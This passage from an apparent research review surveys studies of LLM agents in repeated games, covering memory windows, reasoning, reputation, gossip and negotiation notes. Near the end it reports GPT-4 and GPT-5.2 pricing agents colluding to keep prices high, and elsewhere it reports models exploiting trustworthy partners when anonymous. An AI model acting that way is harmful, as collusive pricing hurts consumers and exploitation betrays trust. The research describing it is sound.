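In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that deleting defections had much less effect. They tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash against a script that always defects, and removed the script's defections from the record at round 14 of 20. Cooperation fell from 26.9% before the deletion to 21.9% after it, about the same drop as in the control runs (25.2% to 19.8%). They conclude that the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation that continued after the evidence for it was gone. But the script went on defecting, so defection remained the best reply,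 and a partner ready to cooperate again would have made a better test.

### Two windows in one game

When copies of a model with short and long windows played each other, the long-window copy usually cooperated less. In the trust game, for example, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 38.0% of the time with a two-round window and 17.7% with an 80-round window. Both copies went through the same game, so different events can't explain the gap.

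The rule from the invented example produces a similar gap. After A's accident in round 10, a player with a two-round window cooperates again in round 13, but a partner with an 80-round window still defects. Because their moves differ, the short-window player defects for two more rounds before cooperating again, and it repeats this cycle every three rounds. Each attempt adds another mismatch to the partner's record, so the partner never cooperates again. Llama-4-Scout-17B's rates in the trust game (32.3% and 4.2%) look much like this, though that may be a coincidence.

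These pairings can't separate length from content, because the long-window copy has a longer prompt and also sees more old defections. They do show how much one long-memory player can lower a group's cooperation. When three copies of GPT-OSS-20B played the public goods game, overall cooperation was 47.4% if all three had short windows, 28.2% if one had a long window, and 15.9% if two did. As with the other results from these groups, the size of the effect varied greatly between models. For Gemma-3-12B, the corresponding figures were 64.5%, 59.4% and 60.5%.

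### Removing the written reasoning

In the main sweep, Liu and colleagues told each model to think about its choice in up to 500 words before making it. They then ran the same games telling each model to output only the action, leaving the rules, record and window unchanged. The largest difference was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B with an 80-round window cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it.

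That is the most extreme of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues' summary of this experiment lists only the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation most, because averages would include many games in which a model cooperates fully with or without reasoning. In their full results at window 80, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17 combinations, lowered it in four, and left it at 100% in the other seven. The average gain over all 28 was about ten percentage points. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

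The memory curse is a decline in cooperation as the window grows, so reasoning makes it worse only if cooperation declines more with reasoning than without it. Between windows of two and 80 rounds, cooperation fell by at least ten percentage points in 16 settings with reasoning and 11 without. The two GPT-OSS models account for seven settings in each count, and the other five models for nine with reasoning and four without. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 90.6% to 1.6%.

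The GPT-OSS models may be a special case. OpenAI trained them to reason before they answer, and Liu and colleagues describe changing only the prompt. An instruction not to explain may have removed the explanation from the reply without stopping the reasoning. If so, the experiment barely tested the effect of reasoning on these two models, and the results for the other five are better evidence of that effect.

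The results without reasoning also look odd at window 3. Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public pool 79.2% of the time at window 3 and never at windows 2 or 5. Llama-4-Scout-17B made the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma 99.3% of the time at window 3 and less than 1% of the time at windows 2 and 5. Both figures are close to the same models' rates with reasoning at window 3 (71.0% and 95.9%), so some of these runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. This wouldn't affect the comparisons at window 80.

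It is unclear what reasoning changed in Llama-3.3-70B. Without reasoning, the copies cooperated in every round, so their record contained no defections and couldn't show how the model would respond to one. Reasoning may have made the model slower to return to cooperation after a defection, or more likely to defect in the first place. The record-replacement experiment suggests that reasoning doesn't rule out cooperation, since the same model, still reasoning, cooperated 97.4% of the time when nearly all of its record was cooperative. Showing the model a record full of defections and asking for a move with and without reasoning could separate the two effects.

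Other research agrees that reasoning can lower cooperation, but it mostly compares different models, which differ in much more than whether they reason. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series struggled to cooperate in a public goods game where players could pay to punish or reward each other, while some non-reasoning models kept cooperation high. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) gave more weight to the partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Such a model would cooperate more with a reliable partner and less with one that has often defected. In self-play, that could stabilize cooperation or speed up its collapse, depending on how the game begins.

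### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues suspected that models keep cooperating over long windows when they reason about the future. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games. They froze its original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this experiment does not test the scaffold.

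Liu and colleagues built the training data from six models' reasoning in the public goods game, keeping texts with words such as "future" and "long-term". Llama-3.3-70B then scored a sample of 12,000 for how forward-looking, coherent and specific about the record they were. Further filtering and removing near-duplicates left 1,843 texts, and 1,751 of these were used for training. The table shows cooperation rates in percent before and after training.

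| Game | Model | Window 2 | Window 10 | Window 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (trained) | Original | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Original | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| | Fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Original | 25.2 | 21.5 | 16.6 |
| | Fine-tuned | 71.0 | 98.2 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | Original | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
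| | Fine-tuned | 92.1 | 97.7 | 100.0 |

The improvement carried over to three games that were not in the training data, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapter changed a general way of reasoning. They didn't select texts by the final move, but 98% of the selected texts ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. They acknowledge that this high percentage weakens their conclusion.

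The trust game results fit that simpler explanation better. The original model's cooperation in this game barely depended on the window, yet fine-tuning raised it by 54 points at window 2, where there was little decline to reverse. That looks like a large general increase in cooperation, which also removes any decline by bringing the rate close to 100%.

The model didn't just memorize the label of the cooperative move. That label was A0 in the public goods game but A3 in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperation also rose sharply. The traveler's dilemma was the least stable game after training, and in some runs the players undercut each other toward the lowest claim. Choosing A3 doesn't show that the model weighs future payoffs, since a model that had learned only the general idea of cooperating would also choose it. Playing the fine-tuned model against a script that always defects would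 help to distinguish the two. A model that weighed future payoffs would soon stop cooperating, while one that had only learned to cooperate would carry on and earn less.

### What the reasoning texts can show

Liu and colleagues also counted forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and "history-following" terms, such as "risk" and "betray", in the models' reasoning texts. At window 80, the forward-looking share of these terms averaged 0.504 in the settings they call immune and 0.340 in those they call cursed.

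In a separate count, the researchers compared defensive words with cooperative ones. When the window grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand, while its defensive words fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. In the other four models counted, cooperative words fell by less, and defensive words fell slightly in three and rose slightly in Llama-4-Scout-17B. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the collapse as a loss of cooperative intent rather than a rise in paranoia.

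These counts can't show whether the language or the behavior changed first. Players who have defected for 300 rounds have little cooperation to write about, so their language could follow from their behavior. The word lists add to the problem, because the forward-looking one includes phrases for continuing to cooperate. The history-following list includes "pattern" and "consistently", neutral words that a longer record makes more likely. In one of the paper's own examples, Llama-4-Scout-17B writes that both players have "consistently" made the highest claim and decides to continue. That sentence counts as history-following, although it is an argument for cooperation.

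In the spatial game, Hishiki and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the sentences in which Gemini 2.0 Flash agents mentioned the past. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average fell from about +0.85 with no recorded encounters to about −0.45 with three. The agents with three encounters were mostly defecting and surrounded by defectors, so they had more defections to report. To reduce this problem, Hishiki and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before cooperation settled, and the average still fell, from about +0.4 to −0.1. But 30 steps is long enough for defections to enter a record of three encounters. The classifier would also rate an accurate report of a defection as negative, whether or not the agent read too much into it.

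Even an accurate count of the words in a model's reasoning would measure only what the model writes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) counted 373 uses of terms like "leverage" and "negotiate" in the private notes of OpenAI's o3, but acknowledges that such text may justify a choice rather than cause it. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), models including GLM 5.3 treated some partners differently, but their reasoning did not clearly mention the relevant fact about the partner.

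Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, intervened in the reasoning of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in 250 prisoner's dilemma games against five kinds of scripted opponent. Each game had 30 rounds, with a ten-round window. They stopped the reasoning after every sentence and measured how likely the model was to name each type of opponent and each move. They also deleted single sentences to see how much the predictions for later sentences changed. The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did, which suggests that the reasoning has some influence on the decision.

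Against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects as mutual defections filled the record. Once all ten visible rounds are mutual defections, the two opponents look the same in the record, and the model can tell them apart only by cooperating and seeing how the opponent responds. A longer window could help because it might still show the opening rounds in which tit-for-tat cooperated. But the model also made mistakes it could have avoided with the record it had. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its reasoning ended with the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier and then abandoned it. It also expressed less doubt as a game went on, whether or not it was right.

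Chaipat and colleagues also looked for ideas in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In one round against tit-for-tat, they could detect "exploit" in the activations 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote it. The model wrote the word only once, so a count of defensive words would have found it once, but they could still detect it in the activations later, more than halfway through the reasoning.

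## What changes when memory follows an agent from one partner to the next?

When the same two players keep meeting, as in the games of Liu and colleagues, each can reciprocate directly. An agent that deals with a stream of strangers needs persistent memory. With this memory, an agent can carry its own habits from one partner to the next. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite often kept a habit formed with one partner when a newcomer replaced that partner, and lost it when the experimenter wiped their memory. Memory can also show how a new partner has treated others. That makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which players help those who have helped others, and a generous act is rewarded later by somebody else.

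### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. In each round, two players are paired, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The recipient makes no choice and will probably never meet the donor again to return the favor. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, everyone gains over time if everyone donates, but each player does better by accepting donations and making none. If two players decide simultaneously whether to donate to each other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to the formula in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026). Both get 2 if both donate and 0 if neither does, while a lone refuser gets 3 and the other player loses 1.

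Image scoring is the simplest way to keep track of reputations. A donation raises the donor's score, a refusal lowers it, and players donate only to recipients whose score is high enough. Whether this deters free riders depends on how often donors know the score. Suppose that players alternate between the two roles, and that everyone donates unless they know the recipient refused last time. A player who refuses saves c. In the next round it is the recipient, and with probability q the new donor knows about the refusal and withholds b. Refusing therefore costs qb on average, and donating is the better choice when

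qb > c, or q > c/b.

For c = 1 and b = 3, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed one third. The table shows a player's average points over two rounds, one in each role, if everyone else follows the rule.

| Chance that the donor knows | Player who donates | Player who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Cooperation also requires players to care enough about future rounds. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that if everyone sees every action and the game has no fixed end, donating can be an equilibrium when γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. A donor gives up c points now and receives b points a round later, which are worth γb now. If players know which round is the last, or can't find out anything about strangers, never donating is the only equilibrium.

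Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known free rider lowers its own score, even though such refusals keep free riders in check. A player who helps everybody avoids that penalty and earns as much as an image scorer when there are no free riders. If indiscriminate helpers become common, free riding is advantageous again. Theorists call these helpers second-order free riders because they leave the punishing to others.

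Second-order norms fix this by considering the recipient's reputation when judging the donor:

| What a donor in good standing did | Image scoring | Norm with justified punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Depends on the norm |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good |

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains that eight norms can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad, and that all eight allow justified punishment. These norms require a longer record than image scoring does, because a player has to know how B behaved earlier to decide whether A was right to refuse B. The scaffold must therefore show more than A's own moves.

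### Twelve agents over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such norms on their own. Their December 2024 study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are all long out of date.

Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor could give any number of its units, and the recipient received twice as many. No two agents met more than once, and the prompt omitted the number of rounds. If every donor always gave everything, the average holding would be 15 units after the first round and then double every round, reaching 30,720 at the end.

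Donors saw a short chain of past behavior. A donor paired with A in round 4 might learn that A gave 60% of its units to B in round 3, that B gave 50% to C in round 2, and that C gave 50% to D in round 1. The donor saw only one of A's decisions, but it could also judge whether B had deserved A's treatment. Vallinder and Hughes considered this the least information that could support justified punishment. In informal tests, their models couldn't make use of a complete record.

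A second kind of memory passed from one generation to the next. Before playing, each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. Afterwards the six agents with the most units survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents' prompts included the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into their own strategy. Over ten generations, strategies could spread and change while the model's weights stayed the same.

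On average, only the Claude societies grew richer over the generations, and they did so in three of five runs. In those three runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that first-generation donations must exceed some threshold for a society to grow richer, though five runs are too few to establish one. In each model's best run, the share that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. In sample strategies from the first and tenth generations, the opening donation rose from 40% to 62% for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o.

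Reputation information can't explain these differences, because all three models received the same kind. After the first round, every donor knew the recipient's latest donation, so q was 1. The benefit was twice the cost, so the condition qb > c held for all three models. Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation was not an equilibrium because the game had a fixed end. The prompt did mention a final round, but the agents didn't know when it would come.

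Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the chain from three steps to one, which changes the memory but not the model. Claude's cooperation then rose less, and Gemini's no longer rose. With one step, a donor can't tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. But a longer chain also shows more of how the population behaves as a whole, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this may be why it helped.

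In another version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending x units to take away 2x. Average holdings rose for Claude, fell sharply for Gemini and barely changed for GPT-4o. The Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, the GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and the Claude agents in 0.06%. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so the Claude agents punished only about four times, too few to have had much effect themselves. The threat of punishment may have raised Claude's holdings, but some of the gain could also be luck, since the Claude runs varied widely both with and without the option to punish.

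### Strangers' records compared with a fixed partner

The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in *CoopEval*, such as GPT-5.2, also played reputation games, in which they changed partners at random every round. In one version, each model saw its new partner's last three rounds. In the other, it also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. The table gives the share of the possible gain that players achieved, where 0% is the payoff from everyone defecting and 100% the payoff from everyone cooperating.

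| Game | Single game, no record | Same partners each round | New partners, own history | New partners, plus their partners' histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Reputation, which lets players see a stranger's record, recovered on average about half as much of the possible gain as a fixed partner did. Its benefit varied widely between games, and in the traveler's dilemma it was no better than playing once with no record. Two arrangements that don't rely on memory worked better than either reputation or a fixed partner. Players reached 70% of the possible gain when they could delegate their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance, and 80% when they could sign contracts that attached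 payments to each move.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can, in theory, support full cooperation, and they show that three visible rounds and an 80% chance of another round are enough in these games. The differences in the table therefore reflect how the models played.

The models punished defection readily but did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history yet. This last comparison mixes reputation with timing, because players lack a history only in the first round, and by later rounds the models had also seen defections in their own games.

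Including the histories of partners' partners lowered the average gain in all four games, although in theory they should help by allowing justified punishment. This may be because the prompt arranges these histories as a nested tree in which the same match can appear several times. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that their wording, rather than the extra information, may have caused the harm. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a simple three-step chain helped older Claude and Gemini models, so this kind of information isn't always harmful.

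The models also earned less in the prisoner's dilemma when the game was likely to last longer. Theory predicts the opposite, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation 2, and the average payoff with partners' own histories was 1.54 when the chance of another round was 70%, 1.41 at 80% and 1.32 at 90%. Each combination ran only three times.

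### Letting the agents write the record

In the two experiments above, the scaffold compiles an accurate record for the player. In a February 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, the agents create the record themselves through gossip. After each decision in a donor game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Before acting, a donor reads all the messages along with its own past experience. Nobody checks whether the messages are true. The control agents use the same decision-making component without gossip, so they know nothing about strangers.

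Zhu and colleagues told the agents to look after their own long-term interest, set γ to 0.99, and paired no two agents more than once. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% |
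| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Every model donated more with gossip, and six of the eight went from never donating to donating most of the time. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. Each agent was a donor only four times, which is too few to show whether the agents would keep donating in a longer game.

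Gossip removes an obstacle to cooperation but doesn't force anyone to cooperate, because universal refusal remains an equilibrium even when everyone gossips. Zhu and colleagues kept the gossip but announced a fixed last round, which makes refusal the only equilibrium again. The reasoning models (the lower four in the table) then mostly refused, while some of the chat models (the upper four) went on donating at high rates. The reasoning models also donated more as γ rose. Piedrahita and colleagues had found that reasoning models struggle to cooperate in a public goods game, but in the donor game they seem to cooperate only when it is in their interest.

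The wording of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip with a plain 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A one-bit signal can support the same equilibrium in principle, so these models relied on something else in the full messages, perhaps a reminder of what the others expected of them.

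Gossip also protected agents against some cheats. When one agent always refused to help and never posted anything, the others helped it less and less as criticism accumulated. In a harder test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two cheats.

### A record that nobody else can see

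A persistent record can reduce cooperation if it stays private. In the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, cooperation among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents collapsed once they remembered past encounters. Each agent kept its notes on an opponent after the opponent moved out of range, so it could recognize a defector who came back, but no other agent could read those notes.

The agents without memory could still see each neighbor's current move, which worked as a kind of public reputation. The simulation differs from the gossip experiment in too many ways for a direct comparison. But private memory doesn't support indirect reciprocity, because a generous act toward one partner doesn't improve an agent's standing with anyone who wasn't there.

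### How models judge a reputation and protect their own

A reputation system also depends on how its members judge each other. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, worked out which norms can sustain cooperation when three players contribute to a shared pool. The 128 most robust pairs of norm and strategy share a principle that the researchers summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players should contribute when both of the others are in good standing, and a player in good standing should not contribute if either of the others is in bad standing.

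Wei and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label actions as good or bad, 50 times for each situation, using neutral names for the two moves. Given only the rules and everyone's reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, almost regardless of who the other players were. This is close to image scoring and shares its flaw. The researchers next tried two longer prompts, one describing what the eight stable norms for pairs have in common and the other stating that the goal was a norm that resists free riding.

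Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of holding back, mainly when both other players were bad. That case has little effect on stability, because it seldom arises in a cooperative society and the successful norms differ on how to treat it. Groups with exactly one bad player matter more for stability, and there the models approved of holding back in only a minority of their answers.

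Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to reliably prevent exploitation in the long run. This is a theoretical prediction, because the models only labeled actions and nobody tried to exploit them. Earlier work they cite found that image scoring can sustain cooperation among three players if everyone contributes only when both of the others are good, so a lenient judge might do little harm if the players are strict. The gossip experiment gives some evidence of how models judge during play. Reasoning models mostly criticized donors who refused, while chat models mostly made neutral comments.

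A player in an indirect-reciprocity game has to respond to other players' reputations and look after its own. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviors in five small open-weight models. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score between −5 and +5. The model was told in half of the trials that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

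| | Three reasoning models | Two instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 12 points | 4 points |

The models reacted much more to the partner's reputation than to the prospect of having one themselves. The condition qb > c depends on the second reaction, because a selfish donor gives only if others will hear about it. In an anonymous single round, a player interested only in its own points would defect whatever the partner's score. These models generally cooperated more with better-rated strangers, which looks more like a learned habit of rewarding good behavior than a calculation about the future. There was a small exception in the anonymous trials, where the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the top score of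 +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were taking advantage of highly trustworthy partners when it could not hurt their own reputation.

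## Does reflection or note-taking change how a model bargains?

In most of the experiments so far, code compiled the record of play and the model only read it. With reflection, the model also writes notes for its own later use.

### The reflection loop

The best-known design comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. An agent attempts a task, gets feedback, writes down a lesson and tries again with the lesson in its prompt:

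```
notes = []
repeat:
    record = attempt(task, notes)
    score = evaluate(record)
    if score is a pass: stop
    lesson = model(record + score + notes + "What went wrong, and what should change?")
    notes = last_three(notes + lesson)
```

The evaluator can be a simple rule, a set of software tests or another call to a model. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only one to three lessons, to keep the prompt from getting too long.

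Shinn and colleagues tried the loop with GPT-3 on 134 household tasks described in text, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The agent completed 130 of them within 12 attempts, while an agent that simply started over stopped improving after six or seven. Some of that gain could have come from seeing a record of the failed attempt rather than from the lesson. They therefore used 100 questions about Wikipedia articles to compare an agent that saw its last attempt with one that also wrote a lesson about it. Writing the lesson raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

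Reflecting on past attempts gives a model less to learn from in bargaining than in a household task, where every attempt starts from the same state and the agent either succeeds or fails. In a negotiation, the other side may have changed its approach since the last deal, and a seller who got $60 can't tell whether the buyer would have paid $70. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a prompt for repeated price negotiations that lists the price and the agent's reward from every earlier episode, then asks the agent to summarize them, reflect and improve. The researchers deliberately left out specific advice, such as raising the price a little each time until the buyer refuses, so the model has to work out strategies like this itself.

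### Five parties and fifteen turns

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports the largest effect of self-written notes on bargaining. Andric simulated three negotiations that resemble negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency brings the affected parties together to agree on a rule before adopting it. In the first, a financial regulator, a large bank, an investment bank, a trade association and a public-interest group discuss limits on banks' trading. The second is the same, except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, a grid authority and four groups of electricity users and suppliers negotiate whose power to cut first in an emergency.

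One party acts on each turn. Its prompt contains the scenario, the last five turns, and a private brief with ranked aims and red lines. It replies with SUPPORT, OPPOSE, CONCEDE, COUNTER or EXIT and a short public reason. There are at most 15 turns, so each of the five parties acts about three times. Every prompt also states that the authority will decide any unresolved issues afterwards, "based on positions taken".

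Andric ran each negotiation under three conditions. In the first, the model kept no private notes. In the second, it still kept no notes, but Andric switched on the provider's reasoning mode, in which the model thinks privately before it answers. In the third, reasoning was off and the model filled in five private fields before choosing its action:

- `MY_CONCESSIONS`
- `THEIR_CONCESSIONS`
- `CURRENT_STATE`
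- `OPPONENT_ASSESSMENT`
- `OPEN_ISSUES`

Each field could hold up to five sentences, and the model overwrote every field on its next turn. This is a reflection loop without a separate evaluator, since the only feedback is what the other parties do.

The table shows how many negotiations ended in agreement. Andric ran each combination of model, scenario and condition 15 times, mostly in April 2026.

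| Model | No notes | Provider reasoning, no notes | Five-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | no reasoning mode | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Only 1 of 315 negotiations ended in agreement without notes, compared with 141 of 180 with notes. Few scaffold changes in this literature affect a fixed model this much.

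Provider reasoning changed the course of some negotiations but not how they ended. GPT-5.2 answered COUNTER on every turn of all 45 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 varied its moves much more. In the electricity negotiation, at least one party softened its position in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of actions, but none ended in agreement. When Andric reran DeepSeek's reasoning condition with a larger output limit, 2 of 45 runs reached agreement.

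Andric classified each run by applying a fixed rule to its last ten turns. A run is a "compromise" if at least 30% of those turns are CONCEDE and they come from at least two parties. It is a "consensus" if at least 80% are SUPPORT or CONCEDE, including every turn of the final round. Otherwise, the authority decides. A run can therefore count as a compromise even if seven of the last ten turns were objections. Changing the thresholds did not change which condition produced more agreement. Andric also read the closing turns of DeepSeek's 15 reasoning runs in the electricity case and found a rejected core demand in every one, so none had ended in a deal that was misclassified. The paper describes no such check on the runs that count as compromises, and some of those may also have left demands unresolved.

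### What the controls rule out

The notes gave the model more room to write, a private place to think and a memory that lasted between turns. Andric tested these three changes separately, mostly with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Condition | Runs that reached agreement |
|---|---|
| No notes, but the same output limit as with notes (Gemini and DeepSeek) | 0 of 90 |
| Five-field notebooks on other subjects, such as process or the form of messages (Gemini and GPT-4.1) | 0 of 60 |
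| Free-form private thinking, with no required fields | 0 of 15 |
| A ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns were left | 0 of 15 |
| Reasoning mode at minimal, medium and high effort | 0 of 90 |
| The five-field notes with the vocabulary of concession removed | 10 of 10 |

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, made no difference either. At 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, every run with notes ended in compromise and no run without notes reached agreement.

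These controls rule out the simplest explanations, at least for Gemini. Agreement came when the model itself wrote about the state of the bargaining, but not when it only wrote a longer reply, kept a notebook on another subject, or thought privately.

The ready-made summary is the weakest of the controls. Andric's abstract describes it as the same notes supplied ready-made, but it contained only each party's record of softening and the time remaining, without the open issues or any assessment of the other parties. It was also only as encouraging as the negotiation it described. If nobody had softened, the summary showed that, and Gemini chose COUNTER on all 225 turns. A closer test would give each party five-field notes written by another copy of the model.

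The notes probably did not work by reminding the model of events it could no longer see. If the parties act in a fixed order, the last five turns include everything since a party's own previous move, and much of the negotiation would be out of view only in the third round. Andric's interpretation is that the notes help a model see when a deal is close, as human negotiators do by keeping track of who has given what. Alternatively, the field for the model's own concessions may prompt it to make one. Removing the word "concession" from the notes tests the effect of the vocabulary but not of the structure, which stayed the same. Andric did not test the fields one at a time, so it isn't known which ones matter.

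Most controls used one small Gemini model, so they may not explain the other models' results. The notes worked much less well for GPT-5.2, which reached agreement in 5 of 15 runs in the first scenario and 13 of 15 in the third. Andric also combined notes with reasoning in the first scenario. DeepSeek still reached agreement in 12 of 15 runs, Gemini in 7 and GPT-5.2 in none. But the GPT-5.2 result is weak evidence because 64% of its turns were unreadable, and the code replaces an unreadable reply with OPPOSE.

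That default can produce a false result by itself. During an outage, every GPT-5.2 call in one batch failed, so the code filled all the negotiations with OPPOSE. The batch would have looked like a complete failure to agree. Andric discarded it and ran the scenario again.

### Whether agreement was the better choice

A party that refuses to concede might be bargaining sensibly. These scenarios have no penalty for leaving issues to the authority, and the statement that it will decide "based on positions taken" gives each party a reason to keep a firm position on record.

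Andric had scripted negotiators play the first scenario without any language model. One type, a time-based conceder, concedes on turn t with probability (t/15)^β, where β is between 0.5 and 3 and differs between parties. With β = 1, the chance is one in three on turn 5 and two in three on turn 10. Groups of these conceders reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Groups of negotiators that supported a deal once they had seen others soften enough reached agreement in 7. A group of reciprocators, which usually concede only after another party has, never reached agreement, and neither did a group that countered on every turn.

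The scripts show that the rules allow agreement and that somebody has to concede first. But they don't show that conceding benefits the party that does it, because a time-based conceder gives way whether or not it gains anything. The scenarios have no numerical payoffs, so we can't tell whether the parties did better with a compromise than they would have under the authority's decision. Andric asked whether models can stand in for people in simulations, and for that purpose universal deadlock is a failure even if it is rational.

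The notes also fail by this standard. They replaced one nearly uniform outcome with another. Of the 141 agreements, 136 were compromises, and Gemini compromised in 42 of its 45 runs. Andric cites research showing that real negotiated rulemaking reaches full consensus in about a third of proceedings. He offers the notes only as proof that agreement is possible under these rules.

### Writing notes and reading them back

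Writing notes may change a model's next move, as written reasoning does, and reading them back may change later moves. Andric's controls don't separate these effects, because none of them has the model write the five fields and then deletes them before its next turn.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms. The firms could not exchange messages, so they could bargain only through prices. Each period, each model's prompt contained market data for the last 100 periods and two files, `PLANS.txt` and `INSIGHTS.txt`, that it had written the period before. The model then wrote its observations, new contents for both files and a price.

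To test the files, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 a market with no competitor and counted how many of 12 runs settled on the most profitable price. The model always wrote both files, but in some versions the code erased one or both before the next period.

| What the model could read back | Runs that settled on the best price |
|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
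| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
| Neither | 6 of 12 |

The model wrote the same kinds of notes in every version, so the difference came from reading them back. Either file alone gave almost the full benefit. Notes helped even though the model could already see 100 periods of data, perhaps because they recorded which prices it had meant to test next. The experiment had no competitor in the market, so it can't show whether notes help two firms keep prices high.

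Two competing GPT-4 agents kept prices high, and so did GPT-5.2 when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026. GPT-5.2's prices averaged 1.79 at the end of the runs, compared with 1.47 in the single-period Nash equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist who controlled both firms.

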